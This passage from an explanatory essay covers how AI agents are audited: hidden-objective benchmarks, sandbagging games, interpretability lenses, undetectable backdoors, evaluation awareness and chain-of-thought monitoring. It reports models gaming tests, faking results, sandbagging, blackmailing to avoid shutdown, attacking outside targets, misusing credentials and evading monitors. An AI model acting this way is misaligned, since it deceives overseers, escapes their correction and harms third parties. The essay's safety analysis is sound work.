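That result is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to show which methods work best, and a team that has learned the secret can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to examine, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, some gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and some cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the tests into their code.

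There are four models for each behaviour because the training varied in two ways. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing an AI system with that behaviour. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them to hide the behaviour. The milder version of this training used example replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised confessions.

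The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 set-ups, with 16 runs on each model.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It gave the model the beginnings of many texts, without conversation formatting, and showed the investigator how the model continued them. The models had learned to keep secrets when answering as an assistant, but some revealed them when continuing a text.

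The internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on the training:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder training | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder training | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
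| Documents | Stronger training | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger training | Down 3.8 percentage points |

The averages include some clear successes. One model in the easiest group was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 runs with an activation oracle. But two of the behavioural tools did slightly better, succeeding in 15 runs each.

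An extra tool could make the investigator less successful. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate the most, to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. In other cases the investigator had good evidence but didn't see what it meant. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which was close to the secret, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the secret.

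Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may get more out of the same tools. Results also depend on how researchers set up an AI investigator. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave automated auditors extra information from a related benchmark. Scores for cheating on coding tasks rose in all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale, although the models under test were the same.

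A principal would want to know what a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds a hidden objective 58% of the time, the chance that a model with a clean result has one is

0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 0.10

The hardest models to audit in AuditBench had learned from conversations and received the stronger secrecy training. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time, averaged across all tools. At that rate, a clean audit would lower a 20% chance of hidden behavior to about 16%.

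### False alarms

Real audits raise false alarms. AuditBench does not measure how often, because the investigator knew that every model had a secret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners that included models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags may end up with too few.

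A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag, which meant doing worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three models did as well as they could. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse investigators. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but not train the models.

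The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three innocent models. They had relied heavily on transcripts and prompting, and the odd habits made innocent models look suspicious. The red team had also trained its sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a genuinely weaker model, which made their mistakes look natural. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests. But the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the team couldn't tell when to trust the results.

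In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The team caught the sandbagger they had missed earlier, but the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. As a result, they still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by labelling all five as sandbaggers.

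Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they can't detect it. They warn that their sandbaggers may be easier to fix than a model that underperforms because of a goal of its own. The study also covered only ten models over two games, with one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often such an audit would go wrong.

### Planted habits and natural ones

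In all of these experiments, researchers planted the secret, usually with a short period of extra training. The goals that worry a principal would arise during ordinary training, and they may look different inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that extra training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, likewise find that how easily researchers can interpret a deliberately flawed model depends strongly on how they trained it.

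Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected responses and work out their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 had to explain a piece of code:

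```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With the inputs 10 and 2, this function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, since it occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts after the investigator changed them to "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues then used these findings to build a prediction test. A second AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some set-ups it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the three tools improved its predictions. They also didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google, even after another AI system had spent a night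 looking for better ways to use them.

The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions included an explicit statement that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour. Planted secrets are easier to find because they don't fit the context. For instance, if a researcher trains a model to keep a word secret, an inspector can look for a concept that is active at the start of the model's reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. Gemma's mistake was harder to find because it came from words that were already in the prompt.

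This is a serious reason for caution about relying on results from planted secrets, but it doesn't show how well the tools would find a natural goal. A habit like Gemma's appears or disappears depending on how a prompt is worded. An agent that wanted more money or less supervision would presumably pursue that goal across many different tasks, which might make the goal stand out as the planted secrets did. But a goal that formed gradually throughout training might be spread more thinly through the network than anything researchers add afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues also tested only tools that read the model's activations, and did not let the predictor alter them to see what happened.

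### Words that a model hasn't said

Kruel's defender in the 2012 debate about source code imagined developers looking directly at the data structures that held an AI's goals and plans. The method that comes closest to this so far is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026. It improves on the logit lens by allowing for the way that a model changes its representations from layer to layer. For each layer, the researchers calculate

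J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which records how a small change in h would affect the last layer's activations, for the same token and for later ones. They average this over a thousand different texts. The lens then multiplies h by J before converting it into words:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the result, W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are ones that the activations tend to make the model output at some point, though it may not output them this time.

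For example, a user writes that they have taken a dose of Tylenol and that "all my pain is gone". Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at the word "is". The top words included "safe" when the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" when it was 8,000 mg. None of these words had appeared in the message, and the model had not yet begun its reply.

The representations that the lens detects also affect what the model does. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model a Spanish text and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the text was in and "Bonjour" when asked for the local word for hello, but it still continued the text in Spanish. The lens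 therefore shows something that the model uses in reasoning, though some of the model's abilities depend on activations that the lens doesn't show.

The lens did well on the model that Marks's group had trained to please biased reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 at the start of replies, even to a question like "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a normally trained version of the model. The logit lens showed neither word. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew how the model had been trained, so they knew which words to count. An inspector who didn't would have had to notice them among more ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

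They also tested a model whose flaws had developed more naturally. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had given it documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was rewarded. It learned to cheat, and also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. Safety training then fixed its behaviour in conversations but not in all of its coding work. When a user asked this model for a program to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply, although nothing in the request called for deception. However, these words already appeared once the model had been given the documents, before it was rewarded for any cheating. The experiment therefore can't show that the lens would reveal a habit learned from rewards alone.

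### Internal evidence in audits of new models

A business that deploys an agent can't use any of these methods on a closed model, so it has to rely on what the developer reports, usually in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) to address questions that nobody could answer in another way, such as whether a model had recognised a test without saying so and whether it was reasoning about its grader. Anthropic had nothing to check the answers against, so it mostly warned readers not to place too much confidence in them.

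Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to several incidents from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that later ran PocketOS's coding agent. In one, the model had to find a bug in an operating system's kernel. When it failed, it decided to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" before it had written any word connected with deception. In another, the model had to improve a program's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false figures.

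Anyone reading these transcripts could already see that the model had cheated. The lens added evidence that the model had represented its action as deceptive, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. This is useful because, as with the Underhanded C Contest, finding a fault doesn't show whether it was deliberate. The lens can also suggest a more innocent explanation. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team, the model left them out of its answer and made up good news instead. The lens showed "fake" and "injection" while the model was reading the results, which suggests that the model left them out because it took them for an attempt to manipulate it.

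Such readings are harder to use for predicting what a model would do in other circumstances. Gurnee and colleagues staged a situation in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when they suppressed the activations for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which signal that the situation is a test. In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda suggests that suppressing these words may mainly stop the model from writing that it is being tested, which would itself change what it does next. He still expects some of the effect to be genuine.

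Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens reveals all strategic reasoning. It shows only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the Spanish experiment suggests that a model can carry out well-practised tasks without the activations that the lens reads. A model that had deceived its overseers often enough in training might also deceive them without those activations.

### Backdoors that inspection can't detect

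Better tools may overcome some of these limits, but not if the person who trained the model was skilled enough and wanted to hide something. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan by slightly changing their application, such as the last digits of the amount. The model is accurate on ordinary applications, so the bank's tests find nothing wrong.

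Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results about models that classify their inputs:

- A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any such model so that people who can only submit inputs and see the outputs have no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the original.
- For two simple kinds of network, the trainer can plant a backdoor that remains undetectable even if the inspector has all of the weights and the training data. No efficient algorithm can tell such a model from an honest one.

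Both results depend on assumptions from cryptography and the theory of computation, roughly that certain well-studied mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. The first requires secure digital signatures, which people already rely on when they install software updates. If the assumptions are right, even a cleverer inspector or a better interpretability tool could not find the backdoor without solving one of those problems.

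This limit differs from Rice's theorem, which concerns methods that have to work for every possible program. Here the obstacle is the amount of computation, since an inspector with unlimited time could check every input to these networks. The second result covers only very simple networks, not the large language models that agents run on, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open which other training methods are vulnerable.

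*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites later work by others that extends these results by writing a hidden backdoor directly into the weights. It shows that a weaker attacker, who can only slip examples into the training data, can't get the same protection. The model has to learn which inputs are triggers from these examples, some of which are labelled as triggers. A defender who has the model, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work.

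Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result is reassuring about attackers who only tamper with data, but the defender still has to find examples of triggers. It doesn't cover an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training, as the company that trains a model does.

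It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can work even for undetectable backdoors, without access to the weights, if the correct answers to the task follow certain mathematical patterns. Taylor and colleagues did something similar in practice when they trained away sandbagging they couldn't identify. But nobody has found a mathematical pattern in the right answers to a task like running a business honestly.

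These results are all about backdoors that someone hid on purpose. Nobody has used cryptography to hide a goal that a model picked up by accident, so inspectors have a better chance of finding it. Inspectors can't use this argument if they distrust the developer, or if an AI agent with something to hide trained the model.

### How much to expect from interpretability

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for trying to see inside models. People can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts until one works. Amodei argued that looking inside might let people block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. He also thought that AI systems were kept out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because they were opaque, so nobody could fully set limits on what they did, and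 a few mistakes in those jobs could be very harmful.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubted that current lines of research, including interpretability, would ever produce highly reliable ways to judge or monitor systems far more capable than people. He still thought interpretability was worth funding as one layer of defence among several, but he objected to calling it the one true path to detecting deception. He thought people who did so were demanding a level of rigour from behavioural methods that interpretability couldn't meet either.

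Nanda and Amodei agree that the research is valuable, and disagree mainly about how much it can achieve. So far the results support Nanda's view. Blocking every jailbreak would require a nearly complete picture of what a model might do, and no current tool provides one. In AuditBench, these tools often did worse than simple behavioural methods, which were themselves far from reliable. By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models in favour of narrower problems, where researchers could test whether a method helped (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

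The Jacobian lens is the best recent evidence for Amodei's side. Nanda repeated its main results on an openly available model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and was convinced that the lens gives access to a kind of working memory. He expects it to help suggest why a model did something strange, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He adds that almost no existing technique does better.

Even its value for suggesting explanations is uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a different tool, the one that describes activations in ordinary language, had helped explain odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data but not the replies. Claude Opus could guess the explanation in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The tools will be more useful if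 they can find causes that nobody would have guessed.

For now, a developer can learn more from a worrying reading than from a clean one. If the lens shows "secretly" and "fraud" while an agent writes a routine report, the developer has good reason to investigate before giving the agent more authority. If no such words appear, the agent may be honest, or it may be deceiving people in a way the lens doesn't detect.

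## Can tests of behaviour take the place of inspection?

A business that runs an agent on a closed model can't inspect the weights, and a developer who can inspect them still has no dependable way to find a hidden goal. But both can test the agent by giving it tasks and counting how often it fails. This works well for tools, and testers can use a simple rule to judge how much a test run without failures proves.

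### What a clean record shows about a tool

Suppose a tool fails with probability p each time someone uses it, regardless of what happened before. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 clean trials, for example, the bound is about 0.1%.

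Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how often people use the tool and how much harm a failure does. An agent like Saul, which made over a thousand calls in a day, would fail about once a day at that rate. That might be acceptable if a failure were a badly worded email, but PocketOS lost its database to a single request. A tester needs 3 million trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

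The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The trials have to involve the same kinds of task in about the same proportions, the tool mustn't change afterwards, and the tester has to notice every failure. With a tool, testers can get close to this by picking trials at random from real work.

### When the agent recognises some of the tests

An agent can deliberately behave well whenever something suggests a test, in order to look trustworthy. The more tests it recognises, the less evidence its clean record provides that it can be trusted.

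Suppose a principal thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is untrustworthy. A trustworthy agent never misbehaves. An untrustworthy one misbehaves in 1% of the cases that it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in a case that it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, its chance of passing 500 of them is

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))⁵⁰⁰

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an agent with 500 clean tests is untrustworthy:

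| Share of tests the agent recognises | Chance that an untrustworthy agent passes all 500 | Probability that an agent that passed is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 61% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 95% | 9.6% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

If the agent recognises none of the tests, 500 clean tests are almost conclusive. If it recognises 90% of them, only about 50 of the 500 can catch it, and the principal learns little. More tests can make up for this. At 90% recognition, 5,000 clean tests bring the probability back down to about 0.07%, and at 99% it takes 50,000. If the agent recognises every test, running more does not help.

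Running more tests works only if it is random which ones the agent fails to recognise as tests. Tests from one source often share features, such as invented company names or suspiciously tidy files, and an agent that notices these in one test will probably notice them in the others. A tester who runs ten times as many tests of the same kind may therefore learn nothing new.

### How often do models recognise tests?

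Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell a test from real use. An early sign came in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval task that a passage might be there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

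*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. It also used questions selected separately for each model, because a question that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always scored highest. The models may be responding partly to style, since every model in one comparison was more likely to judge a conversation real if a Claude model had written the replies.

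These figures can't go straight into the table above, because a score of 0.89 doesn't mean that a model recognises 89% of tests. They also show what models can do when someone asks them directly. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, on the untested assumption that it answers honestly.

Another method counts how often a model, without being prompted, mentions that it may be in a test in the reasoning it writes before acting. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the course of training. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow,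 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models had hardly shown such awareness until 2026, but came close to American ones within a few months.

Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5.

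In one of Apollo's tests, Astra worked on simulated research into the welfare of AI models and could falsify the data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. If a tool had that record, we could use the 3/n rule to put its failure rate in such conditions below 0.015%. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because there was so much evaluation awareness and testing lasted only three days.

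Counting what models write also misses any awareness of being tested that they don't put into words. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's evaluation awareness as significant and not always verbalised. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine each audit transcript with interpretability tools. In 43% of the transcripts, the investigator linked the model's internal sense of being tested to a substantive choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Whether the model behaved better or worse matters a great deal to a principal.

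### Do models behave better when they notice?

The Bayesian example assumed that agents behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence for this. peralice gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. In real tests, models are also rarely told so plainly that they are being tested.

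In a study that OpenAI cited in December 2026, the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings, such as a notice denying access, in a safety test and in similar cases from real use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

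The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it passed 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it passed only 22.8%, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models is a small sample.

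A model may also behave badly because it thinks nothing is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. In some of these runs, it offered malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to win over its developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The Institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the results are weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems.

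Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and testers can't correct for it without knowing which. Overrating an agent is the worse error for a principal, because the agent may get access that it will misuse. Underrating it may mean not giving it a job it could have done well.

### Different aims, same behaviour

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the problem into a theorem. It has three premises:

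- The tester sees how the agent behaves only in a finite set of situations.
- The agent's behaviour can depend on clues about whether it is in a test.
- Two different aims would lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere.

If all three hold, no test confined to those situations can show which of the two aims the agent has.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in real use they are missing half the time. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A second steers by the guardrails and walks into the lava when they are missing. A third tries to save steps, and takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees too few guardrails for the situation to be a test. All three pass every test, so the tester can't tell them apart.

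Any test covers only a finite set of situations. There is also good evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on clues that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to comply when a prompt made clear that it was a test and to behave differently when the same intention was only implied. This shows that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The change in Fable 5.2 is better evidence that it would, though the experiment was much rougher.

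The conclusion follows almost directly from the premise about two aims, because tests can't distinguish two agents that behave identically in every test. The proof would also apply to a route planner that is right about every tested route and wrong about all the others. Such a planner isn't a realistic worry, because only an extraordinary coincidence would keep its errors off every tested route. A strategic agent could show this pattern without any coincidence, because it has a reason to limit its misbehaviour to situations outside the tests. How worried a principal should be therefore depends on how likely training is to produce such an agent, which the theorem doesn't address. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim otherwise, and accepts that tests are informative and good at finding faults.

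A second result in the same paper is more useful to testers. Let R record whether the agent is in a test or in real use, with each equally likely, and let Z be everything the agent can observe. Then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

Here V is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of behaviour. I(Z; R) is how much information the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use. It is 0 if there are no clues, and about 0.69 if the agent can always tell. If it is 0.005, for example, the probability of any kind of behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

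This suggests that testers should remove clues instead of adding more tests of the same kind, but the bound is very hard to meet when misbehaviour is rare. To rule out an agent that never misbehaves in tests but does in 1% of real cases, the information has to be below 0.00005. If the agent's best guess about whether it is being tested is right with probability a, its behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most 2a − 1. Ruling out the 1% case therefore requires the guess to be right no more than 50.5% of the time, and current models can do far better than that with most tests.

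### Reading what the model writes

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This is still a record of behaviour, and it may omit the real causes of what the model does. But it can help distinguish between agents that do the same thing for different reasons. For instance, a model may score low on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and its reasoning may show which.

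Much of what researchers know about evaluation awareness comes from these texts, including the guesses that Hsu and Arnesen's models made about the purpose of the test. The texts can also show what information a model had when it acted. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra often asked the user's permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead with an attack after receiving only automated replies. In some of these cases, it had noted in its reasoning that the replies were automated. A log of its actions would have shown the attack, but not that Astra had gone ahead after recognising that nobody had agreed to it.

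According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring this reasoning helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour in its models. But in a 2025 paper, several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors described the method as "fragile". A year later, OpenAI reported that monitors could learn substantially less from the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra.

The tests behind this finding use a second model as a monitor. After Astra does a task, the monitor sees only its reasoning, only its actions, or both, and answers a question about what Astra did. In one kind of test, the researchers slip a hint into the task and ask the monitor whether the hint changed Astra's answer. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes almost none. When the two models' reasoning was equally long, most but not all of the gap disappeared.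 On certain health questions, the patient's opinion swayed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor.

Astra is also much better at controlling what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI asked models questions and gave them odd instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else, it described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the right answer.

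Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to. When told to underperform, it did so without the monitors noticing. When told to sabotage OpenAI's own systems in a simulation, it could often hide the sabotage from a monitor that read only its reasoning, but hardly ever from a specialised monitor that saw the whole record. OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew about it.

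OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide useful reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so a monitor still has a chance of reading any plan that is too complicated for Astra to carry out without writing it down. But Astra can do considerably more than earlier models without writing anything down, so it needs to write down fewer of its plans. OpenAI warned that if later models continued the trend, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour.

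OpenAI has not found the cause, although it is fairly confident that neither Astra's design nor direct grading of the reasoning is to blame. Astra uses a "looped" network, which passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing each word. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) they worry that other companies might copy and extend this technique until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps. Anthropic also described the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its predecessors.

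### Making tests more like use

Defenders of testing can answer that models recognise tests because the tests are unrealistic, and that testers can make them more realistic. OpenAI tried this with Astra, using 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to a certain point and let Astra produce the next turn. Another language model simulated the responses of any software that Astra tried to use.

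A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) for severe misbehaviour, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) on the same tasks. When one user asked Astra only to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read messages in the company's Slack workspace. A fixed set of tests might not include anything like this, because the test designers would have to think of it first.

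Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model had mentioned being tested, Astra received 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reasonable evidence that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor at this kind of work. It is weaker evidence of how often Astra misbehaves, because Astra could have recognised any of the tests without saying so, and this could have affected its behaviour.

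OpenAI also gave a judge model pairs of one real and one simulated record and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The simulation is therefore quite realistic. But even if no observer could do better than this judge, behaviour could in principle differ by up to about 15 percentage points between the simulation and real use (2 × 0.574 − 1 ≈ 0.15). That is far larger than the rate of severe flags OpenAI counted, which was less than a tenth of one percentage point.

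Tests also have to become more realistic as models improve. Infobae, citing OpenAI, reports that more capable models are quicker to detect inconsistent software responses, artificial data, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke them, so a test setting that was realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next.

More realistic tests do not always expose more misbehaviour. Slater and colleagues gave automated auditors a real codebase to draw on when inventing scenarios. In the two pairings of auditor and model that had shown much cheating, the average cheating score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 on a ten-point scale. The models may cheat less when the work looks real, which would mean that the artificial tests had exaggerated the problem. But the codebase may also have made the auditors less inventive in tempting the models.

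A tester can instead look for the worst an agent will do. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. These auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were holding up their work, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that what such auditors find depends on their access and resources, and doesn't show how often a problem occurs in real use. The 3/n rule therefore doesn't apply to their results. These searches are most useful when they find a failure, because a principal then knows what to guard against.

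### Watching the agent at work

Observing an agent in real use avoids the problem of making tests realistic. If somebody checks all 3,000 invoices an agent has handled and finds them correct, the principal can be fairly confident about the next few hundred. This is better evidence than any simulation can provide, and it doesn't require a theory of the agent's goals.

Gathering this evidence is riskier than running a test, because any failures do real damage. The evidence also covers only the conditions in which the agent worked. If somebody checked all 3,000 invoices, the record doesn't show what the agent would do unchecked. Checking a random sample in secret is better, as long as the agent can't work out which invoices are in it. But the record is still weak evidence of what the agent would do with control of the bank account, where an agent planning a treacherous turn would have more to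 gain.

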